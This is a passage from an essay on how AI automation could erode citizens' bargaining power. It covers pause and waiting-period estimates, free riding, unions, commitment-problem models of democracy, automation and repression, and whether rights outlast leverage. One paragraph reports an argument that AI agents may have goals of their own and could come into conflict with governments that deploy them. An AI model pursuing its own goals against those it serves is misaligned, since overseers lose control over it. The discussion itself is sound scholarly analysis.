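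The waiting period would gain a few months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence, with a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. The delay is modest because researchers would keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for, so the agreement between the two estimates adds little confidence.

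In the worked example, five extra months would lengthen a one-year window by more than 40% and a ten-year window by about 4%. If leverage halves every three years, the extra months would not leave enough time to set up a fund that takes as long as Norway's did. Firms could also spend the waiting period installing models already on sale, in which case deployment would hardly slow.

Other policies act directly on deployment. Amodei suggests tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work. These would protect incomes more than leverage. Leicht wants governments to preserve vital human roles, which would do more for leverage.

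Much longer delays would probably need other countries to agree. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead, and so wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by negotiations with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Leicht also doubts that a ban could last, given the lost productivity and foreign competition. Even if a treaty were possible, it would take time to enact, and citizens would keep losing leverage while diplomats negotiated it.

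Passing protections a year sooner gains as much time as delaying automation by a year, and a legislature can often do so without the consent of AI companies or foreign governments. Norway's parliament created its oil fund before there was a surplus to deposit, so the legal structure was ready when the money came. Legislators could set up a public fund for AI shares in the same way, while little money is at stake and voters can still pressure the government.

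## Why the public may not act in time

A dockers' union that expects automatic cranes within five years does best to bargain now, while a walkout would still close the port. Citizens who expect to lose their leverage have the same reason to demand lasting protections early. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but hardly any said it decided their vote in the November 2026 congressional elections.

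### Free riding and organised opposition

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation for this kind of inaction in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A protection that covers everyone also covers people who did nothing to win it, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose a constitutional guarantee would be worth $50,000 to every citizen, and one more volunteer would raise the campaign's chance of success by one in a million. The volunteer's expected gain is five cents, which is less than the bus fare to a meeting.

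Small groups escape this problem more easily because each member has a lot at stake. A tax on AI could cost a handful of companies billions each, so they have good reason to pay for lobbyists. The political network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced support. Its funders include Silicon Valley investors and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Its affiliates supported candidates from both parties, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

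Free riding can't fully explain how people behave, since millions vote and march when they would be better off staying at home. Still, far more people support a cause than work for it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Almost 43% said they would sign an online petition about AI and automation. Only about 3% did, although the survey gave them the link.

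### Leverage that nobody misses yet

People with steady jobs have little reason to think about what they could win by withholding their work. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts no real backlash until job losses pick up. It puts the threshold at a two-point rise in American unemployment that the public blames on AI, but describes this figure as a guess. It also cites a survey in which economists forecast unemployment of only 6% in 2030, even if AI advances rapidly. If the threshold and the forecast are both right, the backlash might not start by 2030, even if governments could already run essential services without their staff.

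Many people also expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own. In Battiston and colleagues' baseline group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But only 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found a similar gap in the United States and Germany, where a majority saw technology as a major threat to employment but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. The gap may be closing, since the 27% is seven points higher than a year earlier.

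Uncertainty about the pace of AI gives people another reason to wait. Anyone who expects machines to replace most workers around 2060 can reasonably put off campaigning. Politicians also don't yet know which voters will lose their jobs, so they don't know whose support to seek.

### Whether information changes what people demand

If ignorance were the main obstacle, warnings should make people demand more. The best evidence that warnings can do this comes from *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2022), which asked 4,284 members of the American labour force how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Half the participants then learned the average answer people in their own occupation had given in 2020.

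Workers who learned of a risk 50 to 100 points higher than their own guess wanted tax rates 4 points higher and a basic income roughly twice as large. An accurate forecast would surprise most workers much less. Bad news also made people more inclined to join a union but less inclined to vote, so they might gain some leverage at work while neglecting the formal power they already have as voters.

Other experiments found little or no effect. In a survey of 2,440 American adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some respondents that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the warnings, taken together, increased concern about unemployment but did not change support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. Only the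 2060 date significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs, perhaps because it seemed more credible, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The survey took place in March 2024, when a forecast of mass automation by 2026 must have sounded far-fetched.

Zhang ran three experiments on how people respond to workplace automation. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) reports that making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers. In the experiment by Arntz and colleagues, scientific findings about automation calmed people and moved their policy demands in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed before.

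Battiston and colleagues tested political messages instead of forecasts. Some participants read a statement by a fictional politician who warned that AI would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. The warning raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 64%, but it did not make people more willing to sign a petition. An optimistic statement cut willingness to sign by 3 points, and a balanced one by 3.5. The effects on policy views had disappeared when the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later.

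Using AI may affect people differently from reading about it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 British adults and had some of them use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, yet became more supportive of progressive social policy.

Reading a paragraph on a screen is a weak substitute for watching a neighbour lose a job, so these results don't rule out a much stronger reaction to real layoffs. But they suggest that campaigners can't rely on warnings alone. They also provide little evidence about demand for lasting protections, because Battiston and colleagues offered participants nine policies, including minimum wages, unemployment benefits and a tax on robots, but no constitutional guarantee or public stake in AI companies.

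### What voters asked for in 2026

Americans want more control over AI than they have. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% thought it was developing too fast (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In another poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies (Quinnipiac University Poll 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*). Across 37 countries, more people expect AI to cause job losses than job growth (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

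Voters put other issues ahead of AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Shortly before the vote, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came first. Afterwards, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. The two results are compatible if many people cared about data centres but cared more about something else.

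The side that wanted to limit data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and the measures that passed included five full bans and twelve partial ones, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*. The issue was already contentious enough in these places to reach the ballot, but opposition extends beyond them. In Ohio, which held 21 of the votes, a university poll found 71% support for a temporary statewide ban, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

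So people can overcome free riding when the threat is a data centre near their homes, but they mostly voted over electricity bills, water and noise. A town that bans a data centre gains no share of AI's profits and no say over how the government uses AI, and the company can build in the next county. Some of the anger did concern who holds power. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at a Newsweek event that voters felt the world was "less and less in their control". Voters have not yet turned that feeling into a demand for any particular protection.

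Politicians have given voters few such demands to adopt. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, less than 1% of speeches were about AI and work. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55.2% concerned adopting AI or investing in it, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training and 2.3% compensation. Radical-right parties, which often attract workers threatened by automation, mostly joined the mainstream right in favouring adoption.

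Workers may also blame the wrong cause. *Misattributed Blame* argues that people threatened by automation often blame globalisation, and then demand policies that do little for them. Others may give up on politics. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics. The link was strongest among people who valued their work for more than the pay. This is a correlation, and gloomy people may expect the worst from both AI and politics.

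### What unions have won

Unions are a useful test because they already have members, money and the ability to strike. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (July 2026) reports that the NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. When Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission, its journalists forced the company into arbitration, and managers dismantled the tools. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a ban on replacing actors with AI replicas without their consent. At the video game company ZeniMax, managers must negotiate with the union before deploying new AI tools.

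These protections expire with the contracts that contain them, and American union contracts usually last only a few years. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television contract ran out in June 2026. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts got a longer contract, which restricts port automation for six years, until September 2030. After a contract expires, an American employer must generally keep most of its terms while negotiating a new one, but can impose its final offer if the talks reach a genuine deadlock. A union therefore has to defend its AI clauses with whatever leverage it has left. If leverage halves every three years, the dockworkers will have a quarter of their original leverage when their contract expires.

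Few workers have even this much protection. Axios reports that unions represented 11.2% of American workers in 2025. The share was about 36% in education, training and libraries, but only 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. Programmers and analysts are among the workers most exposed to AI, so they are poorly placed to bargain over it. High pay and perks gave many technology workers what one labour advocate calls an "illusion of protection".

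Workers who expect automation to reach them later have less reason to campaign for protections now. In Golin and Rauh's survey, run before ChatGPT was in wide use, workers in protective services put their risk of losing their jobs to automation below a quarter on average. That category includes the police, whose cooperation rulers badly need. Transport workers, whose strikes can also do a lot of damage, put their risk at nearly half, which is more encouraging. A broad campaign would need to persuade people who feel safe to use their leverage for programmers and junior analysts before they need help themselves.

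### How quickly a backlash could come

Leicht thinks it would take far less than mass unemployment to make AI a national issue. He told ChinaTalk that a sudden blow to one industry or region could do it, particularly if it hit young graduates, because so many parents would sympathise. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* adds that voters judge the economy partly by how people like them are doing, so the political reaction can spread well beyond those who lose their jobs.

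If that is right, the timing may be better than it looks. After a two-point rise in unemployment, more than nine in ten American workers would still have their jobs, so an angry public could still use most of its leverage, unless machines could already do the strikers' work.

Officials also seem willing to act. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as the midterms approached. Leicht expects both parties to decide that they cannot face another election having done nothing. But officials could easily settle for small measures. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* finds that state bills on AI and work mostly limit surveillance and automated decisions about hiring and firing, and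 that none it found prepares for mass displacement.

The public has won much more in the past. The same essay credits the New Deal partly to pressure from strikers, the populist senator Huey Long and the Townsend movement for old-age pensions, and the British welfare state to wartime mobilisation and organised labour. But the Depression had hurt the financial elite too, which made the New Deal easier to pass. An AI boom would make the owners of AI richer while other people lost their jobs, and the owners could spend some of that money opposing reform.

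The Industrial Revolution is a closer parallel, and political reform then took most of a century. The Chartists, a British working-class movement, did ask for lasting power, including the vote for all men. Parliament rejected their national petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848. British workers could recover from those defeats because the mines, mills and railways still depended on their labour, and later generations could try again with more leverage than the Chartists had.

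## Why promises made under pressure are broken later

Suppose citizens do act in time, and a general strike forces a government to promise everyone an income from AI. The strikers go back to work. A few years later, machines can do most of their jobs, and the finance minister wants to spend the money on something else. The strikers can no longer enforce the promise by striking again. If they saw this coming, they had little reason to settle for a promise.

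The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy on this commitment problem. In its background to the economics prize they shared that year, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) notes that institutions that serve society badly often persist because of this problem.

### Why elites extended the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, describe a country where a rich elite sets the taxes and a poor majority can threaten revolution in some years, when unrest is easier to organise. The elite can calm people by taxing itself and sharing the proceeds while the threat is strong, but it stops paying when the threat fades. The poor can predict this, so temporary payments may not prevent a revolution. Giving them the vote works better, because they then set the tax rate even in quiet years. The elite accepts those taxes because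 it would lose everything in a revolution.

Suppose a transfer is worth 10 to citizens in each period, and they value a payment next period at 0.9 of the same payment today (0.9 is the discount factor). They could revolt now, but in each later period there is only a 10% chance that they could revolt again. The ruler promises to pay the transfer forever, but will pay it only when citizens could revolt. Citizens get 10 now. A guaranteed 10 in every later period would be worth 90 today, but they have only a 10% chance of getting each payment, so the later payments are worth 9 and the whole promise is worth 19. A permanent vote that secures the transfer in every period is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. If a revolt is worth 50, citizens should reject the promise and accept the vote.

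Citizens would gain as much from the promise as from a revolt if they could threaten revolt again in about 44% of later periods. So citizens who can often threaten revolt are less likely to get the vote, because the ruler can satisfy them with payments. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state under an oligarchy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

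AI would move citizens towards the other extreme. If they are losing their leverage for good, the chance that they can threaten the ruler later is close to zero, and the ruler's promise is worth little more than the first payment.

If a ruler breaks a promise, citizens might also punish the ruler by revolting at the next opportunity. In the lecture slides *14.773 Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, Acemoglu (2026) shows that fear of revolt can make an elite keep paying something in quiet periods. But the amount it can credibly promise shrinks to nothing as the chance of another opportunity to revolt approaches zero.

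In *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to the theory's original paper. In the version Acemoglu now teaches, there is a middle range in which the elite extends the vote only some of the time, and revolutions do happen. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread statements by Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 Reform Act, as support for their thesis. Neither the correction nor Osborne's criticism affects the logic of the commitment problem, but the criticism weakens one piece of evidence that the problem drove reform in Britain.

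### How long the vote has to last

In the original model, the elite can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people from politics is difficult once they have formed parties. Elites in Latin America have often thought it worthwhile anyway. In *Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson note that many military coups there aimed specifically at reducing redistribution.

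So let s be the chance that the vote survives each period once citizens have lost their leverage. Its value falls from 100 to

10 / (1 − 0.9s)

| Chance the vote survives each period (s) | Periods it lasts on average | Value to citizens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 100 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 69 |
| 0.89 | 9 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 36 |

The vote is better for citizens than a revolt only if s, its chance of surviving each period, exceeds about 0.89. A vote at that threshold has less than a one-in-three chance of surviving ten periods. Citizens could therefore sensibly accept a vote that they expect to lose within a decade, so acceptance by both sides is poor evidence that a settlement will last.

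Citizens who care more about the future need the vote to last longer. A revolt worth 50 is equivalent to receiving 5 in every period forever. If citizens discount each period by only 2%, perhaps because they are thinking of their grandchildren, that income is worth 250. The vote is then worth more than the revolt only if s exceeds about 0.98, which means the vote would have to last about 49 periods on average.

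### How elites can offset the vote

People can also keep the right to vote but lose the influence it gave them. Acemoglu's slides summarise a model that he and Robinson published in 2008, in which a small elite of landowners and a large number of citizens compete over whether employers may coerce their workers. The more powerful side gets its way. Citizens' power comes from their numbers and varies with luck, and having the vote adds a fixed amount. Landowners can buy actual power, for example by lobbying, at the same price in a democracy as in a dictatorship.

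Suppose the vote adds 20 units to the citizens' power, and each of ten landowners can buy a unit of power for one unit of money. In this model, each landowner spends two more units of money under democracy than under dictatorship, which exactly cancels the citizens' gain and leaves coercion equally likely in either system. This happens because each landowner keeps buying power until another unit costs more than it is likely to bring in, and they reach that point at the same balance of power whether or not citizens can vote.

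The elite wins more often if it has fewer members and more money at stake, and the owners of a few very profitable AI companies would meet both conditions. Giving citizens a more powerful vote can backfire, because the elite then has more to lose and fights harder. But if the vote gives citizens so much power that buying it back is not worth the price, the elite may give up, and democracy becomes permanent. Democracy is also more secure if money buys less power in it than in a dictatorship, which is a reason to pair any new right with limits on lobbying and political spending.

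It is surely too pessimistic to assume that elites exactly offset the vote. The slides cite a 2013 study by Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues, which found that democracies collect more tax than other governments, so the vote has some effect. But the study also found that democracy had little or no effect on inequality. Elites may have offset the vote, or middle-class voters may have kept most of the benefits.

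### When power shifts quickly

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that a commitment problem can lead to war. A declining state may attack a rising one, even though both would prefer a peaceful deal, because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Robert Powell, also a political scientist, later showed that bargains can fail if power shifts quickly compared with what one side can hand over in the meantime.

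The same reasoning applies to citizens and rulers. In the example above, the ruler can pay at most 10 per period, and a revolt today is worth 50 to citizens. If a revolt next year would be worth only 40, the ruler will offer citizens just 40 next year to prevent it, which is worth 36 today. With the 10 the ruler can pay now, waiting is worth at most 46, so citizens do better by revolting now. If a revolt next year would still be worth 45, waiting is worth up to 50.5, and the two sides can reach a deal.

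A deal is possible only if the value of a revolt falls by less than about 11% a year. If leverage halves every ten years, and the value of a revolt falls with it, the annual fall is about 7% and a deal is possible. If leverage halves every three years, the annual fall is about 21% and no payment the ruler can afford will be enough. Slower automation would therefore let rulers make offers that citizens have good reason to accept, as well as giving citizens time to organise.

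This assumes that citizens can see the decline coming. Most American workers do not worry that technology will make their own jobs obsolete, so they may be more likely to accept a worthless promise than to revolt over it.

### How automation can favour repression

Rulers can also respond to a threat with force. Acemoglu finds that when the theory includes repression, democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. This is because the poor have little to gain from a revolution in a very equal country, while in a very unequal one, voters would tax the rich so heavily that the rich would rather pay for repression.

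*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) adds automation to this picture. In its model, either machines or workers can do each task. One class owns all the machines, and everyone else lives on wages. Firms automate a task whenever machines are cheaper. As machines accumulate, they take over more tasks, and workers receive a smaller share of national income.

Revolt is a coordination game, in which each worker's best choice depends on what the others do. Workers who join a revolt lose their wages and are rewarded only if enough others join. Nobody knows exactly how strong the government is, but each worker has a rough impression. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the government's chance of survival equals the sum of the wage and any other loss from joining, divided by the reward for success. If the wage is 20, the reward is 50 and there are no other losses, the government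 survives 40% of the time. The reward grows with the income of capital owners, so the government becomes less secure as profits rise relative to wages.

No single firm causes a revolution by buying robots, so firms ignore this risk and automate more than capital owners as a group would like. A government acting for all the owners would limit automation. If it had no other tools, it would choose the level that maximises total wages, even though it cares only about profits. This is because higher profits make revolt more attractive in the same proportion, which cancels their benefit to the owners. Rulers have sometimes behaved this way. The Roman emperor Vespasian is said to have rewarded an engineer for a cheap method of moving heavy columns, then refused to use it because the poor needed the work.

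The government can also redistribute, by taxing everyone and spending the money on public services that rebels would lose. This becomes more expensive as machines spread, because falling wages leave workers with less to lose and the government has to make up the difference. The tax rate approaches 50% as machines take over nearly all work. Repression costs a fixed share of output however much work machines do, so automation makes it more attractive compared with redistribution.

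### When the government switches

Once machines do nearly all the work, the government represses if the revolt threat, β, exceeds

α / (4(1 − χ)(1 − R))

The threat β is the reward for joining a successful revolt, relative to capital income per worker. α is how much workers value each unit of public spending, χ is the chance that a revolt succeeds despite repression, and R is the share of output that repression costs.

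With α = 4, χ = 0.05 and R = 0.65, the threshold is about 3.01, so a revolt threat of 3.25 ends in repression. If R rises to 0.70, the threshold rises to about 3.51, and the same threat leads to lasting redistribution.

These results come from comparing what the owners can expect to keep out of every 100 units of output. Redistribution takes 50 in tax, and the government survives about 62% of the time, so they keep about 31 on average. Repression costs 65, but the government survives 95% of the time, so they keep about 33. If repression costs 70, their average falls to 28.5, so they prefer to redistribute.

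The paper's main theorem describes what happens as a country accumulates machines, provided that no revolt succeeds along the way:

- If the threat is at or below the threshold, the government always redistributes.
- If the threat is somewhat above it, the government starts by redistributing and switches to repression when the stock of machines reaches a critical size.
- If the threat is strong enough, the government represses from the start.

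The middle case is the most worrying for anyone who hopes to rely on a generous government. Workers could share in the gains from automation for years and see no sign that this would end. The government could stop sharing them without changing its aims, because it was always doing whatever was best for the owners. In the example with a threat of 3.25, the owners choose repression even though it slows the long-run growth of their capital from 10% to 4% per period, because redistribution leaves them with too high a risk of losing everything.

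Few governments spend even a tenth of national output on their armies and police combined, far below a repression cost of 65% or 70%. If repression cost a tenth of output and left a 5% chance of revolt, owners in a highly automated economy would keep 85.5 out of every 100 units on average, so they would choose repression over any tax above 14.5%. Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI surveillance could reduce the cost further. But a realistic figure should also include lost trade, sanctions and the departure of skilled people.

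Posing less of a threat would not always make workers better off. The paper excludes threats so weak that redistribution could remove the risk of revolt entirely, which in this example means any threat below 2. If its formulas are extended to these weaker threats, the government would redistribute only enough to keep the peace. In a highly automated economy, that means a tax rate of β/α, so workers would get a tax of 25% with a threat of 1, 2.5% with a threat of 0.1, and nothing if they posed no threat.

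New kinds of work do not solve the problem either. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, firms can invent new tasks for people, but they invent too few because they ignore the benefit to political stability. A government acting for the owners could correct this, but the threshold for repression would stay the same.

### Coups against democracy

In another extension, the country starts as a democracy. Workers are the majority and vote for the highest tax the government can collect. Capital owners can accept this tax or overthrow the government and repress the workers. In a highly automated economy, they back a coup if the tax rate exceeds 1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R). This threshold is about 67% when repression costs 65% of output, but only 14.5% when it costs 10%. With less automation, owners tolerate higher taxes, so a democracy could last for years before they turned against it.

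Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful in *Liberalism Forever*, their August 2026 defence of markets and democracy. They argue that if one private company owned all the AI labour, voters could easily expropriate it and share out the wealth, or regulate it heavily. They think this would be stable as long as a small minority of voters produced most of the wealth, citing as evidence the high tax rates that high earners in liberal societies have long faced.

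That record comes from economies that still needed most of their people, so it is weak evidence of what owners would tolerate once that need ended. On the other hand, the model makes a coup too easy, because owners agree on it without difficulty and pay nothing beyond the normal cost of repression. Real owners would have to win over or defeat an army they do not command, and some of them would probably prefer high taxes to the risk of prison.

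### What the model leaves out

Workers in *Automation and Repression* bargain by revolting, not by striking. The potential rebels are such a small part of the workforce that production barely changes if they stop work. The model therefore omits the loss of leverage that most concerns Drago and Laine. It also holds the threat of revolt constant as machines spread. Adding strikes would probably make repression less attractive to a government at first, because it cannot easily force people to do skilled work well. As machines took over that work, repression would become more attractive, so the government might switch to it later but more abruptly.

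The model does not include constitutional limits. Taxes in a democracy are limited by the economic damage they do and by the owners' ability to hide their capital or move it abroad. A constitutional right could still matter if it changed the other numbers in the model. For example, if soldiers refused to carry out unconstitutional orders, repression would cost more or fail more often. A constitutional cap on taxes might also protect democracy by removing the owners' reason for a coup. But the owners would then face their own commitment problem, because a large enough majority could repeal the cap.

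The model cannot show what broad ownership would do either, because its workers own no capital. If they held shares that they would lose by revolting, they would have less reason to revolt, and the government would have less reason to repress them. They might also vote for lower taxes on profits. Large shareholders could still be tempted to seize the workers' shares, but the model leaves this out because only rebels seize capital in it.

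The historical evidence is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the Mexican state responded with repression when miners feared that machines would replace them, while American authorities responded to similar protests, including the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, by finding new ways to compensate workers. The United States had much more capital than Mexico, so this comparison on its own is evidence against the claim that capital accumulation favours repression. It could still fit the theory if repression was more expensive in the United States. The paper calls for systematic evidence on how automation affects politics.

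### Whether the threat of revolt would disappear

Goldstein and Salib accept that democracy works partly as a commitment to share wealth. They add that the vote is hard to revoke because doing so takes broad consent or a coup. They doubt that the threat behind it would vanish, and they reject the comparison between AI economies and oil states.

AI may help governments detect conspiracies, but new technology could also strengthen citizens by making powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. Leaders might then have more to fear from their citizens than they do today.

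Cheap weapons would be a poor substitute for a strike. A strike needs many people, so a ruler who wants to end it has to offer something to many people. If a handful of people could build a devastating weapon, the ruler could try to find them or buy them off, and would have a strong excuse to watch everyone else.

Their other reason is that AI agents may have goals of their own. A government that used them to make human resistance impossible could end up in conflict with the agents instead. Agents with very little wealth might demand taxes and transfers, much as poor citizens have. But they would be bargaining for themselves, so people would benefit only if the agents cared about them or needed them as allies.

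Even if people kept the ability to revolt, they might not gain lasting protections. In Acemoglu and Robinson's original model, a ruler who faces frequent threats can offer payments instead of the vote. In *Automation and Repression*, a strong threat leads the government to spend its money on repression.

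## Whether rights outlast the power that won them

In Acemoglu and Robinson's models, a ruler reconsiders in every period whether a promise is still worth keeping. Real governments rarely behave like that. Britain has paid old-age pensions since 1909, through two world wars and several financial crises, although pensioners cannot bring the country to a halt by striking. On the persistence view, rights like this survive long after the power that won them has gone, whereas on the erosion view they survive only while somebody could still make trouble for a government that withdrew them.

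### Why rights might persist

The view that rights outlast the power that won them starts from habit. Most officials, judges and soldiers follow established rules without asking what they would gain by breaking them. A clerk who has paid child benefit every month for ten years will keep paying it unless somebody gives a reason to stop.

Rights also create their own defenders. Once a pension exists, pensioners plan their lives around it, shops depend on their spending and a ministry employs staff to run the scheme. Taking a right away is also harder than never granting it. A government that has never held elections can carry on without them, whereas one that wants to abolish them has to win over legislators, judges and probably generals, any of whom might refuse.

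The remaining premise is that elections let voters tax wealth that did not exist when they won the vote. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters do not want to starve, and that if AI displaced most workers, most of the electorate would demand redistribution, not just a poor minority. They draw on selectorate theory, which explains a leader's policies by how many supporters the leader needs to stay in office, so the argument does not depend on voters having jobs. A dictator who needs a few hundred generals and tycoons can buy each of them a villa, but a prime minister who needs millions of supporters cannot, and will find it cheaper to provide things everyone can use, such as schools and roads.

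Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, are even more optimistic. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in the answer. They note that public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10% of national output in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first, and that much of it supports people who do not work. They calculate that if AI multiplied American output by ten and tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult more than $150,000 a year. They doubt that the rich could prevent this, since the rich have not managed to prevent existing redistribution.

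That record is less reassuring than it looks, because people who receive benefits without working have always lived among people who work. Children have parents with jobs and votes, and most workers expect to be old one day. Nobody knows how a state would treat its pensioners if almost nobody worked.

Barnett and colleagues use Qatar to suggest what a state that hardly needs its citizens' labour might look like. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, while citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. So such a government can still be generous to its citizens. But Qataris cannot vote their emir out, so their pensions are closer to a gift than a right. Migrants have no vote either, and they do most of the work but get few of the benefits.

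### Why rights might erode

The first argument for the erosion view is that rights become harder to enforce as citizens lose leverage. A government then faces weaker consequences for breaking one promise and has less reason to keep the others.

Sympathy between people could weaken too. Leicht argues that people accept welfare spending partly because most of them work, face similar risks and can imagine needing help themselves. After full automation, the few who still owned and ran things would not share those risks. They might sympathize with everyone else at first, then wonder why they were paying for people they regarded as freeloaders.

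Governments can also weaken a right without repealing it. In 1980 Britain stopped raising its basic state pension in line with earnings and tied it to prices alone. Pensioners still received a pension every week, but over the next three decades the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. Someone could shrink a guaranteed income from AI in the same way, by keeping the guarantee but changing how officials calculate the amount.

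The British government restored the link between pensions and earnings in 2011. Pensioners vote in large numbers, which surely helped. Leicht's most serious worry is that people who have lost their leverage could not win such a reversal. Democracies often make mistakes, but their citizens have had ways to force a correction. The British case suggests that votes can sometimes force one without strikes, at least in a country where most other voters are still workers.

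Leicht's example is the American government's recent cuts to foreign aid, which took up only about 1% of the federal budget. The cuts count against the hope that rich societies will always maintain spending that is cheap and useful. They are weaker evidence about how a society will treat its own citizens, because the people who lost the aid had never been able to vote in American elections.

### What the two views predict

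Leicht sorts opinions on full automation into three positions. On the "thin veneer" view, democracy and welfare depend on people's bargaining power and will disappear with it. On the "deep utopia" view, people want to look after each other and will do so more generously as they get richer. Leicht prefers a "thick veneer" view, on which institutions and shared values would last for some time after people lost their leverage, then fade.

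| Position | First years after automation | Later decades | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin veneer | Governments cut rights and benefits as leverage falls | Most people get subsistence or less | A group keeps costly rights long after losing its leverage |
| Deep utopia | Redistribution continues | Redistribution grows with wealth | A rich society abandons people it could easily support |
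| Thick veneer | Little changes | Cuts accumulate and people cannot reverse them | Rights remain intact for generations, or people without leverage win them back |

Believers in a deep utopia and in a thick veneer therefore expect much the same first decade. Suppose a right has a 2% chance of disappearing each year if the erosion view is correct, and a 0.2% chance if the persistence view is. It then has an 82% chance of surviving ten years in one case and 98% in the other, so ten good years would tell an observer almost nothing. Over fifty years the chances are 36% and 90%. (These rates are invented.)

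Part of the disagreement is over whether AI could make everything so cheap that nobody would bother to object to the cost of keeping the whole population comfortable. Leicht argues that cheaper production does not always make a particular way of life cheaper. A coal miner's standard of living in 1900 would cost very little to provide today, but nobody sells it, because homes, medicine and transport have become better and more expensive.

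Leicht concludes that even an optimist should prepare for a thick veneer, since people may be unable to stop the decline by the time it shows. By contrast, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and that they will have powerful AI to help them respond. But it also accepts that power could end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. Those people would be well placed to respond, but everyone else would depend on their willingness to do so.

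### What oil did to dictatorships

Oil provides the closest historical test, because it has given some governments a large income that few citizens help to produce. Political scientists call a government that relies on such income a rentier state. In theory, its ruler can keep taxes low and public spending high, which gives people less to protest about, and use the remaining money to buy the army's loyalty.

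Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, doubted that income from oil and minerals makes countries less democratic. Earlier studies had mostly compared countries with each other over a few decades, so other differences between oil states and the rest could have explained the oil states' dictatorships. Haber and Menaldo instead used data going back to 1800 to track how each country changed as its resource income rose and fell. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as that income grew. Nineteen became more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

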